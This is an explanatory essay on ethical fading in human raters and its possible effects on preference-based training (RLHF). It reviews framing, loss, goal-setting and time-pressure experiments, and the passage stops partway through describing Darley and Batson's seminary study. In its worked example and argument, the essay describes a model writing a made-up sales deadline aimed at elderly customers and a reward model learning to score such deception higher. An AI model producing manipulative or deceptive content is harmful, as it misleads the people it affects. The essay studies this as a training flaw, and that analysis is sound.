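# Ethical fading in human raters and its consequences for preference-based training

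## What raters are asked to do, and what ethical fading means

Preference-based training tunes a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that does what users ask. The people who make the judgments are raters, also known as labelers or annotators. Ethical fading, a term from the psychology of business ethics, means that people who concentrate on a goal can stop seeing the ethical side of their situation. If a company tells raters to reward helpfulness, and looking for helpfulness makes them miss what is wrong with an answer, their choices will not train the model to avoid it.

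### From a rater's choice to a tuned model

A user asks a model for an email that will get lapsed customers to renew a subscription, and mentions that many of them are elderly. The model writes two versions, and a rater has to say which is better. Answer A is warm and brisk, and it warns readers that their old price disappears at midnight on Friday, a deadline the model made up. Answer B lists what the subscription includes, what it costs and how to renew. A will probably bring in more renewals, while B is honest and rather dull.

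The standard account of what happens to that choice comes from the project in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers at a time, and each ranking was broken down into pairs like A and B (a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs). OpenAI used those pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much raters would like the answer. In the last stage, raters supplied no labels. The language model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in the raters' place, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the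 scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two answers. The chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the prediction is that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Training runs the formula in the other direction. For each pair it computes the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it adjusts the reward model until the total penalty is small.

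The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to both emails changes nothing, and no particular score marks the point below which an answer is unacceptable. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on the screen. A dishonest email can therefore earn a good score because it was compared with a dull one.

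The formula also doesn't represent raters' reasons for their choices. In the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward represents whatever aspects of the answer the annotator happens to be using. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, since people produce them under instructions and time pressure. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists what a reward model compresses into one number, including honesty, tone and "whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward". Some interfaces collect more than a bare choice. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the trainers reduced each rating to a plain A or B before fitting the reward model.

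It is hard to say how much of this still describes the newest models. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, but that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the judging is done by humans and how much by other AI systems. A worry about human raters applies directly to the human judgments and only indirectly to the AI judgments.

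### What fades, and why

*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) introduced the term in an argument against ethics training. Such training assumes that executives will choose better if they see the moral components of a decision more clearly. Tenbrunsel and Messick thought that this missed the usual failure, in which executives have good principles but don't notice that they apply, because "the moral colors of an ethical decision fade into bleached hues". They attributed this to self-deception, which lets people act in their own interest while believing they have kept to their principles. In their model, a cue in the environment triggers the self-deception, the person then classes the decision as a business or legal matter instead of an ethical one, and this classification leads to the bad conduct.

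They named four enablers of self-deception. The most familiar is euphemism, as when a company says it is "right-sizing" when it lays people off, or calls its accounting "aggressive". The second is the slippery slope, where people grow numb with repetition and each step is too small to look different in kind from the one before. The third is error about causation, which lets people place the fault elsewhere, for instance by treating a lie of omission as less their own doing than a spoken one. The last is a view limited to the self. People can only imagine others' experience from their own position, so they misjudge how their conduct affects them.

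It is easy to imagine all four in a rater's work, although Tenbrunsel and Messick had executives in mind. Marketers use the euphemism "creating urgency". A rater who has read two hundred countdown emails this month may no longer notice the countdown. The user, not the rater, sends the email. A thirty-year-old rater who wonders whether the Friday deadline would fool anyone is likely to imagine a reader of the same age.

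However, the 2004 theory rests on self-interest, and the rater gains nothing when a pensioner renews in a panic. Raters do have an interest in finishing quickly and satisfying whoever checks their work, but this is a weaker self-interest than the theory describes. A later definition fits them better. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, define fading as a process in which the ethical elements of a situation drop out because they are "masked by other salient issues relevant to the purpose or goal". This definition requires only that the person have a goal, whether or not it is selfish.

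Rees and colleagues open with an example that looks much like a rating task. An investment adviser sees nine years of returns for each of four funds and has to recommend one to a client. Most people choose the fund with high returns and hardly any bad years. Its figures follow those of a fund that fed money to Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose business was a fraud, and no honest fund could have produced them. People were asked which fund to recommend, and suspicion did not come up. Some of them may not have known that such returns are impossible, which would be ignorance rather than ethical fading. Rees and colleagues answer that sophisticated investors made the same choice, and they quote a trader who knew the figures could not be right and recalled that "you'd stop yourself from wondering".

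Bazerman and Tenbrunsel had already extended the idea to people who judge the work of others, which would include raters. In a 2011 newspaper essay, quoted in Mockingbird's *Ethical Fading, Vested Interests and (Un)willful Misconduct* (2011), they wrote that fading also "causes us to overlook the unethical behavior of others", and gave as examples the auditors and credit-rating agencies that had access to damning data before the financial crisis. The parallel with raters is imperfect because the auditors and agencies had fees at stake.

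Rees and colleagues acknowledge that much of their 2019 paper is reinterpretation. They review findings on power, competition, anonymity and other conditions that make negotiators behave worse, and propose that fading might explain each one. In one of the experiments, negotiators with a chance to win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. Fading would produce that result, but so would a deliberate decision that $100 is worth a lie. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure what people noticed as well as what they did, and the same applies to studies of raters.

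### Before, during and after

Rees and colleagues also adopt a three-phase account of when fading happens. In the prediction phase, before a decision, people think about the kind of person they want to be and expect to behave accordingly. In the action phase, they focus on practical concerns and pay less attention to the ethical side. In the recollection phase, they think about their principles again and remember their conduct as closer to those principles than it was.

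The University of Notre Dame's *We're not as ethical as we think we are* illustrates the gap with a 2001 study by Woodzicka and LaFrance about a job interview in which a man asks a young female candidate questions such as whether people find her desirable. Of the participants who imagined the interview, 68 percent predicted that they would refuse to answer. In the actual interview, nobody refused, and 52 percent ignored the harassment and answered. The study is striking evidence of a gap between prediction and action but weak evidence of fading, because a candidate can recognize that a question is harassment and still answer it because she wants the job.

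The phases matter in practice to anyone who employs raters, because what raters say beforehand or afterwards doesn't show what they saw while they were comparing A with B. If asked in advance whether they would reject an email that deceives old people, most will surely say yes. If asked a week later whether they did, they may say yes again.

### Three routes to the same label

Suppose the rater picks A. She may have read both emails as sales copy, found A more compelling and never seen the deadline as a deception. This is an unnoticed flaw. It would still be one if she had noticed that Friday appears nowhere in the user's request but considered the deadline good technique, because she would have missed the ethical problem. Only an unnoticed flaw can count as ethical fading, and only if the goal caused the rater to miss it. Missing the deadline because she skimmed the email at the end of a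 shift would not count.

She may instead have seen the deception and minded it, but decided the flaw was outweighed because A was so much better written and the user could strike out one sentence. Or she may have thought B was the better answer overall, but set the flaw aside and picked A because her guidelines instructed her to rank helpfulness above everything else.

In all of these cases, the dataset entry records that A was chosen and B was rejected. The reward model receives the same push towards A, and no later analysis of the entry can recover which case it was. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the general term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data. Their examples include quirks of human thinking and the mixing of labels that people gave under different criteria.

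A remedy for one case can be useless in another. If the rater did not notice a flaw, telling her to give more weight to honesty achieves little, because she has not seen anything to apply that weight to. She needs a prompt to look, such as a separate question about deception, or the company needs raters who look unprompted. If she noticed the flaw but decided that other qualities outweighed it, the company disagrees with her about how much a false deadline matters, and has to state a weight or hire people who hold a different view. If she set the flaw aside because she was instructed to, she does not need to change, because the company can rewrite its own rule.

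So it matters which case is common, but asking raters directly can distort the answer. The question "Did you notice anything deceptive?" is itself an ethical cue, and it can lead raters to notice deception they had missed. A better design gives similar raters the same pairs under different instructions and compares what they report, preferably in answer to an open question.

### Seeing the wrong and excusing it

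Readers most often confuse fading with moral disengagement, an idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Bandura argues that people keep to their standards because they expect to reproach themselves if they don't, but that they can suppress this self-reproach. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) list eight ways of doing so in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*. People justify the harm by a worthy purpose, give it a mild name, or compare it with something worse. They pass responsibility up to an authority or spread it across a group. They play down the consequences, and they dehumanize or blame the victim. The 1996 study measured how readily 799 schoolchildren near Rome accepted such excuses, so its data come from a very different group and setting than adults working on text.

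Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, teaching material from the University of Texas, makes the usual distinction between fading and disengagement. In fading, a person stops seeing the ethical issue, while in disengagement they still see it but find a way not to be troubled by it. A disengaged rater knows that the Friday deadline is a lie, but tells himself that the company asked for helpful answers, so the lie is the company's responsibility. A colleague who follows the same guideline but criticizes it in the comment box also sets the lie aside on instruction, but still minds it.

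Moral disengagement and ethical fading are distinct at any one moment but harder to separate over time. Euphemism is listed as a contributor to both. Moore, in *Moral Disengagement in Processes of Organizational Corruption*, hypothesizes that disengagement dampens people's awareness of the ethical content of their decisions, and Rees and colleagues likewise think that diffused responsibility can contribute to fading. If that is right, a rater who excuses invented deadlines in his first week may no longer notice them by his sixth. A study that tested him only once would classify him differently depending on the week.

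### The argument to be tested

The case that ethical fading damages preference-based training has four steps:

1. A goal frame, meaning a description of a task that names one aim as what counts, can hide ethical features from people who would otherwise object to them.
2. Raters work under goal frames.
3. Their labels therefore leave out some ethical flaws.
4. Training on those labels passes the omission on to the model.

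The first step is a claim about people in general, and experiments on business and ethical framing bear on it. Documentary evidence supports the second, since Ouyang and colleagues state that they put helpfulness to the user first during training. Neither step establishes the third, which is the most open to challenge. Raters might notice false deadlines whatever their guidelines emphasize, and a rater whose label doesn't penalize a false deadline may have noticed it but decided that the response's strengths outweighed it.

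The third step also depends on raters making the same omissions. If one rater in ten misses the deadline at random, the other nine outvote her. But raters who all read the same guidelines may all miss it, and then collecting more labels from them does not help. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about a different cause, the stress of long work under distressing conditions. They argue that shifts raters share would not necessarily cancel when a company pools their labels. They propose a way to audit for such shifts but leave open whether the shifts exist.

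The fourth step is mostly mechanical, and "omission" is too mild a word for it. Raters who miss the dishonesty of the Friday deadline still respond to its persuasive force, so they score A higher for the persuasion without marking it down for the dishonesty. The reward model then learns to give invented deadlines higher scores. Other parts of training may counteract this, and how strongly they do so varies between companies.

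No published study appears to have traced ethical fading all the way from raters to a trained model. Such a study would give raters a goal frame, record which ethical flaws they noticed, train a model on their labels and look for the same flaws in the model's output. Lambert calls the link from data to behavior "largely unaudited" even for the ordinary aims of RLHF.

Two studies come fairly close. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the wording of the question put to raters. One wording steered them towards judging a stretch of behavior by the reward it collected, and another by how far it fell short of the best available, with the aim of shifting their labels to match. Datasets from the steered questions led to near-optimal behavior more often than those from a neutral question. This is good evidence that the framing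 of a question can affect a trained system through the labels, but the task had no ethical aspect for raters to miss. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), one set of annotators checked model outputs for specific types of error while another judged overall quality, and the overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes a model's outputs disproportionately assertive. But these errors were factual rather than ethical, and the overall scores cannot show whether annotators overlooked them or saw them and cared less.

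## Experiments on business and ethical framing

The idea that a goal can hide the ethical side of a decision owes much to an experiment on fines. In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found that people kept an environmental promise less often when breaking it carried a small fine than when it carried none. They proposed that the fine led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. Later experimenters tried to produce that change directly and measured how much people lied.

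### A small fine and a broken promise

In an experiment that Weber, Kopelman and Messick describe in a review of research on cooperation, participants played the manager of a factory that emits toxic gas. The industry had agreed to run scrubbers, which clean the gas, 80 percent of the time to satisfy environmentalists and head off legislation. Scrubbers were expensive to run, so a single factory could save money by cheating while the others complied. But if most factories cheated, legislation would follow and raise everyone's costs.

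Some participants, acting as factory managers, learned that nobody would inspect them. Others faced either a weak sanction, with a 5 percent chance of being caught and a $50,000 fine, or a strong one, with a chance above 50 percent and a $2 million fine. A cheating factory would therefore pay $2,500 on average under the weak sanction and more than $1 million under the strong one. Most participants cooperated when there was no sanction, and in two studies the weak sanction lowered cooperation. Managers who cared only about money should have complied at least as often under the weak sanction as under none, because even a small expected fine makes cheating slightly less attractive.

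Tenbrunsel and Messick also asked participants what type of decision they were making. *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021) reports that 96 percent called it a business or an ethical decision, although they could also have chosen legal, environmental or personal, or written in their own label. Sanctions made people more likely to answer "business", and those who answered "ethical" cooperated more. A third study supported the rest of the explanation, that the size of the sanction matters only to people who see the decision as a business one. A manager who is comparing costs considers the size of the fine, which at $2,500 is small, but one who is asking whether to keep a promise does not.

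The experimenters assigned the sanctions, so the sanctions caused both the fall in cooperation and the change of label. Participants chose the label themselves, however, and someone who means to switch off the scrubbers has a motive to call the decision a business one. Weber and colleagues, one of whom ran the original experiment, report evidence that sanctions affected choices through the label. The theory predicts this, but people who pick a label to suit their choice could produce much the same pattern.

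Sanctions can also backfire in other ways. *When Punishment Fails* (Houser, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) notes that researchers have blamed both the incentives a threat creates and the intentions it reveals. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that people who were able to punish a partner trusted that partner less and offered lower wages, and the partner cooperated less in return. Nobody in the factory scenario offers wages, so that mechanism can't explain the 1999 result. A simpler explanation might be that a $50,000 fine with hardly any inspections suggests that the authorities regard the breach as minor. Conversely, Chui and Grieder (2019), in *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, found that people judged wrongdoing to be more unethical when the system for investigating it was stronger.

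### Assigning the frame

Assigning the frame avoids the problem of participants choosing their own labels. Batson and Moran did this in 1999 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) reports that players cooperated more when the instructions called the game a "Social Exchange Study" than when they called it a "Business Transaction Study". The difference disappeared when the experimenters led players to feel empathy for the other person. Other researchers also found more cooperation when a game's name referred to "community" than when it referred to "Wall Street", although the payoffs were identical.

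These results show that a label can change conduct, but Kopelman and colleagues see no consensus on why. In a two-player game, players can also use the label to guess how the other player will behave. Someone who expects to be betrayed on "Wall Street" may betray first in self-defense while fully aware of the ethical issue. The word "business" also has no fixed effect. Elliott, Hayward and Canon had all participants read about business strategy before a game in which they could contribute to a common pool. Those who had read about entrepreneurial strategies cooperated less than those who had read about cooperative ones.

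Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann chose the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the offer, so participants could not excuse a lie as self-defense. The pot held $87, but the recipient knew only that it held between $5 and $90. The participant made an offer and stated the size of the pot, and could make a low offer look generous by understating that size. The researchers measured lying by how far the stated amount fell short of $87.

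In Study 1, 219 people recruited online played this game for hypothetical money. Most first watched one of three one-minute commercials from the same company, while a control group watched none. The business commercial advertised a large tablet screen as a way to raise productivity at work. The ethical one showed a woman using technology to help children communicate, and encouraged viewers to think about the good they could do. The general one showed people using smartphones socially.

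| Commercial | Mean understatement of the $87 pot |
|---|---|
| Business | $15.25 |
| Ethical | $5.76 |
| General | $19.25 |
| None | $16.09 |

The $9.49 gap between the business and ethical groups is statistically significant (p = 0.03) and amounts to about 0.4 of a standard deviation. In every group the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so there were probably many honest reports and a few large lies. If all the liars within each group understated the pot by the same amount, the published figures would fit a business group in which about 24 percent understated it by $65 and an ethical group in which about 9 percent understated it by $62. This calculation is not a reported finding, but it suggests that the frame changed how many people lied more than how much each liar took.

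The most relevant result for raters is that people who watched the business commercial lied no more than people who watched no commercial, while the ethical commercial lowered lying. Rees and colleagues suggest that a business frame is already the default for most people. Their data do not fit this well, since 95 percent of those who saw the business commercial said they had adopted a business mindset, while viewers of the general commercial favored no single mindset and lied at least as much. A simpler explanation may be that people lied at a certain rate unless something reminded them not to.

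If the same holds for raters, a guideline that stresses helpfulness may do no worse than one that stresses nothing in particular. Deleting the word "helpful" would then change little, and the company would have to add an ethical cue instead. But besides bringing ethics to mind, the ethical commercial urged viewers to do good, and participants could easily have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see next.

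### Changing how people think within a frame

In Study 2, students in a university laboratory spent a minute describing a picture of a stack of money, the tablets of the Ten Commandments or a fish, and then played the same game. After exclusions, 179 students remained. Those who had described the money understated the pot by $9.01 more than those who had described the tablets, almost exactly the gap in Study 1. The estimate was less precise than in Study 1, with a standard error of $5.37, and the difference was only marginally significant. The data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large.

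The fish group's results complicate the lesson of Study 1. This group understated the pot by $5.66 less than the money group and only about $3.35 more than the tablets group. Taken at face value, these differences suggest that the money raised lying more than the tablets lowered it. Neither difference is reliable in this sample, but Study 2 does not independently support the claim that only the ethical cue matters.

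The study's main purpose was to find out how the frames differ. After the game, students in the ethical condition reported weighing costs and benefits less, caring more about the recipient and thinking more abstractly, meaning that they focused on why they were doing something rather than on its details. When Rees and colleagues controlled for these answers, the $9.01 gap shrank to $0.92. However, the students answered after they had lied or told the truth, and someone who has just cheated a recipient has reason to report little concern for that person.

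Studies 3a to 3c addressed that problem by directly changing how participants thought. Online participants wrote about what matters in a business decision or an ethical one, then completed words such as "profit" or "virtue". Before the game, the experimenters also encouraged a style of thinking from the other frame. The table gives the mean understatement first without that encouragement, then with it.

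| Study | Encouragement | Business frame | Ethical frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a (137 people) | Write out a cost-benefit analysis | $21.89, then $16.29 | $5.45, then $22.88 |
| 3b (151 people) | Think about the recipient as well as oneself | $26.15, then $12.85 | $6.42, then $10.46 |
| 3c (210 people) | Describe a Monday two years away instead of next Monday, to induce abstract thinking | $18.75, then $7.77 | $12.05, then $14.69 |

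Study 3a is the closest of these to a rater's situation. Its participants had just written about ethical decisions, but asking them to weigh costs and benefits raised their lying to the level of the business group. A company that opens its guidelines with a paragraph on ethics and then gives raters a scoring sheet may be doing something similar. The prompt's wording could also explain the result, though. It asked people to compare the costs and benefits "to you", and some may have taken that as a hint that the game was about their own gain.

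Studies 3b and 3c are more encouraging, because in both a small change to the task cut lying in the business frame by half or more. However, the comparison group in Study 3b had to write about how the decision would affect themselves, instead of getting no prompt. This may have increased their lying and made concern for the recipient seem to reduce lying more than it does.

### Lying knowingly and failing to notice

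All these experiments measure behavior, but ethical fading concerns what people notice, which the dictator game is poorly suited to measure. A participant who reports a pot of $25 has just read that it holds $87, so he knows the number is false. He may have lost sight only of the fact that reporting it is wrong, like a rater who realizes that the model made up the Friday deadline but considers it ordinary sales technique.

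The rival account is that people recognize the lie but believe the situation allows it. Poker players know that bluffing is deceptive and consider it acceptable, and many people think of bargaining the same way. Rees and colleagues (2019), writing on negotiation, cite writers who hold that some business negotiations require deception. Participants who see a commercial about productivity or a page on business decisions may infer from it which rules apply. The hypothetical money makes this account more plausible, because no real recipient loses anything and a participant could reasonably treat the false number as a move in a game.

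Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann draw on the organization theorist James March's "logic of appropriateness", in which people ask what someone like them does in a situation like this. A frame helps them answer by selecting the rules that apply. The theory does not settle whether a frame keeps ethical rules from coming to mind or leads people to consider those rules and conclude that they don't apply. Batson and Moran called their result a "business exemption on moral motivation", which sounds more like the second.

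One question in Study 2 comes close to measuring perception. After the game, students rated how much their allocation had been an ethical decision, and the ratings differed depending on which picture they had described, as fading predicts. But the question mentioned ethics, and it came after the lie, when students who had cheated had a motive to deny that ethics had been involved. Fading therefore remains only a possible explanation after the 2021 experiments, as it was in the 2019 paper.

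The best-known business example has the same ambiguity. In the 1970s Ford sold the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011), in *Ethical Breakdowns*, write that they "suspect" few if any of the executives believed they were making an unethical choice, because a cost-benefit analysis had turned it into a business decision. In that analysis, Ford put a price on deaths and calculated that lawsuits would be cheaper than the repair. Yet the engineers knew of the danger from crash tests, and the article quotes a company official who said that anyone who took the problem to the executive Lee Iacocca "would have been fired". An engineer who keeps quiet for fear of losing his job has noticed the flaw. Fading may still describe the executives, but Bazerman and Tenbrunsel infer it from the form of the analysis.

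Raters also differ from all these people in that they judge someone else's work and don't lie themselves. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe experiments closer to the rater's situation. In one, participants read about a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised it to $15. Participants who read only one version judged the company more harshly when it raised the price itself, although patients paid more when it sold the rights. Those who read both versions judged the sale less ethical.

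This result is mildly encouraging for preference-based training, where raters see two answers side by side and can notice a harm they would miss in an answer read alone. But the experimenters asked directly how ethical the company had been, while raters asked which answer is more helpful are not prompted to consider ethics.

In another experiment, "auditors" approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They earned a share of the contents for each approval and risked a $5 fine if caught approving an exaggeration. Over 16 rounds, the estimates rose to the same suspiciously high level, either in small steps or in a sudden jump. Auditors were twice as likely to approve the final estimates when the rise had been gradual. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel conclude that the gradual change kept auditors from noticing the exaggeration. That is probably true of some, but others may have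 noticed and judged that they were less likely to be caught after a slow rise.

### Replications and retractions

Problems in behavioral ethics research over the past decade affect some of the methods above. The tablets in Study 2 are based on a 2008 paper by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, in which people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a set of number puzzles than people who tried to recall ten books. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organized a replication in 25 laboratories. People who could cheat claimed 1.45 fewer solved puzzles after recalling the commandments in the original study, but 0.11 more in the replication, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The replication did not directly test Study 2's method, which showed a picture instead of asking for recall, but a picture seems unlikely to succeed where deliberate recall failed.

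Evidence that images of money influence people is also weak. In the first *Many Labs* project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested whether a faint picture of banknotes made people more supportive of the existing social system and found no effect across 36 samples. Lodder and colleagues (2019) pooled 246 experiments on reminders of money and found a modest average effect, along with clear signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. The largest effects came from laboratory studies of behavior in which people handled money, which differs from describing a photograph of it.

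Journals have retracted several papers in the wider field of dishonesty research. A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments, which used mileage reports to a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had supplied those data, denied fabricating them. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of tampering in four papers by Gino. One was the 2012 paper, where the evidence concerned a different experiment, and journals retracted the other three. Gino has denied falsifying data.

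None of the framing experiments described here is among these four papers, but the people involved overlap considerably. Bazerman co-wrote both the retracted 2012 paper and the 2019 account of fading, and he ran the auditor experiment with Gino. This overlap isn't evidence against the 2019 account or the experiment, but it is a good reason to want an unconnected laboratory to replicate the auditor result before relying on it.

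Study 3a of *It's Just Business* had only about 34 people in each condition. The paper reports the rise in lying after the cost-benefit prompt as significant at p < 0.001, but the printed test statistic corresponds to about 0.009. The key results of Studies 3b and 3c are barely significant at the 0.05 level. A footnote mentions earlier studies that the final paper leaves out, and results this close to the threshold are less persuasive when readers cannot see all the studies.

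The best-supported finding is that the description of a task can change how people behave in it, because several research groups found this using different labels and games. The fall in cooperation under a weak fine is also reasonably well supported, since it appeared in two studies and is contrary to what one would expect from the financial incentive alone. The drop in lying after an ethical commercial is plausible, but it needs a replication with real stakes and a less obvious message, and Study 2 should be treated as weak evidence until someone repeats it with better cues. The effect of the cost-benefit prompt would matter a good deal to anyone who writes rater guidelines, but the evidence so far comes from one small study. We still don't know whether any of the participants failed to notice that they were doing something wrong.

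## Experiments on losses, targets and time pressure

The framing experiments changed what participants thought a decision was about. Raters also work under tight time limits and can easily lose their jobs, and psychologists have tested whether such pressures make people behave less ethically.

### The same odds as a gain or a loss

People tend to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. In *Bounded Ethicality* (2009), Kern and Chugh tested whether people are also more willing to be dishonest to avoid a loss.

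In Experiment 1, 55 students imagined they wanted to buy a competitor's business. They could hire a consultant to call contacts inside the firm and find out whether it was in trouble. Some read that they had a 25 percent chance of gaining the acquisition, and others read that they had a 75 percent chance of losing it, which are the same odds. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who read about losing rated their likelihood of hiring the consultant at 4.66, and those who read about gaining rated it at 3.77. The gap is about half a standard deviation, but with so few people it falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level.

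Experiment 2 used live negotiations between 46 pairs of part-time MBA students. One student in each pair acted for a family that would sell its property only for "tasteful use". The other acted for a developer of high-rise hotels, who had told the agent not to reveal the plan. The developer's agents earned a commission if they bought the property, and Kern and Chugh again described their chances as a gain or a loss. Among these agents, 65 percent lied about the property's intended use in the loss frame, against 33 percent in the gain frame. The published statistics fit 13 of 20 agents lying in the loss frame and 8 of 24 in the gain frame, and the difference would not have been significant if one of those 13 had told the truth.

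In Experiment 3, 93 people imagined selling a stereo before a trip abroad. They had no other offers, and rated how likely they were to claim they did if a potential buyer asked. Kern and Chugh told some of them to answer as quickly as possible, on instinct, and others to take their time. Among the hurried participants, willingness to lie was 5.46 in the loss frame and 3.88 in the gain frame. Among those who took their time, the difference was not significant.

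Hurry appears to have made participants more sensitive to the wording without making them more willing to lie overall. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages put unhurried participants at roughly 4.7 in the loss frame and 4.5 in the gain frame, which makes them about as willing to lie as hurried participants when both frames are averaged. The time pressure was slight, since hurried participants took 10.2 seconds on average and the others 13.3. In a further study with 162 people and the consultant scenario, Kern and Chugh found that telling people to hurry or to take their time made no difference to what they chose.

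Kern and Chugh did not measure whether participants saw anything wrong with what they were doing. A separate group of 37 people rated hiring the consultant and inventing an offer as clearly less ethical than the alternatives, but being asked directly about ethics may have helped them notice the difference. Rees and colleagues propose that fading explains the results, because people facing a loss automatically focus on whatever would limit it. Experiment 2 provides evidence against this explanation, because buyers in the loss frame rated themselves as less honest than buyers in the gain frame did. Many of them apparently knew, by the time they filled in the questionnaire, that they had misled the seller.

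### Larger studies find no effect of losses

Later research gives good reason to doubt this effect. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, list eight earlier reports that people cheat more to avoid losses, including Kern and Chugh's, and seven that failed to find this. They also ran seven new studies with 3,803 paid online workers, who could cheat by misreporting random numbers, overstating their test scores, or looking up an answer online. People did cheat, but the average difference between loss and gain frames was 0.004 of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.061 to 0.069. The difference in Kern and Chugh's first experiment was about seven times the upper end of that interval.

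One of the seven studies also put people under time pressure. Participants had two minutes for 15 logic questions and then reported their own scores, earning or keeping 50 cents for each correct answer. They claimed 6.05 correct answers in the gain frame and 5.98 in the loss frame. When the experimenters marked the answers, the average was 1.90. *Framing effects and social context as determinants of dishonest behavior* (Leisge, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no significant effect of loss framing among 238 people, each of whom worked under both frames. It did find more cheating online than in person, which may be relevant because many raters work from home.

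Neither paper directly replicates Kern and Chugh, whose participants lied to another person in a negotiation or an imagined sale. Zeif and Yechiam also point out that their participants stood to lose money they had just received and had not earned. A rater who fears losing a job has more at stake and has earned what she might lose. Still, the 2009 experiments are a weak basis for an argument about raters, because much larger studies find no similar effect.

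Zeif and Yechiam also found that explicit instructions reduced apparent cheating, an effect that would be easier to use. When they told people not to consult online resources, 9.7 percent gave an answer that matched the search engines' answer, compared with 23.2 percent when they said only that the study measured people's ability to solve problems independently. The explicit wording also raised the share who understood that looking things up was forbidden, from 59.8 to 85.6 percent. Some of the apparent cheats therefore hadn't realized that they were breaking a rule.

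### One word short of the target

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, studied what people do when they miss a target. They gave 154 students one minute in each of seven rounds to make as many words as possible from seven letters. They told some students only to do their best and gave others a target of nine words a round, which about one person in ten could reach. Some of the students with a target also earned $2 each time they met it.

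Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so their answers seemed anonymous. But an extra round used different letters for each student, which let the experimenters match each workbook to its answer sheet.

| Instruction | Students who overstated at least once | Rounds with eight valid words in which students claimed nine |
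|---|---|---|
| Do your best (57 students) | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Target of nine words (44 students) | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Target of nine words, with $2 a round (53 students) | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

A target with no money attached increased the number of false claims, and the further increase with money was not statistically significant. Students who overstated in some rounds but not others made an average of 7.46 valid words when they lied and 5.00 when they told the truth. Students also tried to appear honest, and only one in the paid group took a dollar for a round they had not claimed to win, although nobody was watching the envelopes.

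Schweitzer and colleagues argue that most of the false claims were deliberate. Counting to nine is easy, and the students had at least 25 minutes. Careless students should also have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, but students with a target overstated significantly more. This rules out random mistakes but not biased checking. A student with eight good words and one doubtful one may be quick to accept the doubtful one if it completes the target, without deciding to lie. That would also explain why false claims were most common when students had eight words. *Motivated to disengage* offers another account, in which people committed to a goal notice that what they do to reach it is wrong, but find excuses so that it doesn't bother them.

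### Seminary students in a hurry

The experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) is the oldest of these and comes closest to measuring what people noticed. Darley and Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to another building to record it. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help a robbery victim whom two religious men have passed by. Others were to speak on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the other building was ready for them, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

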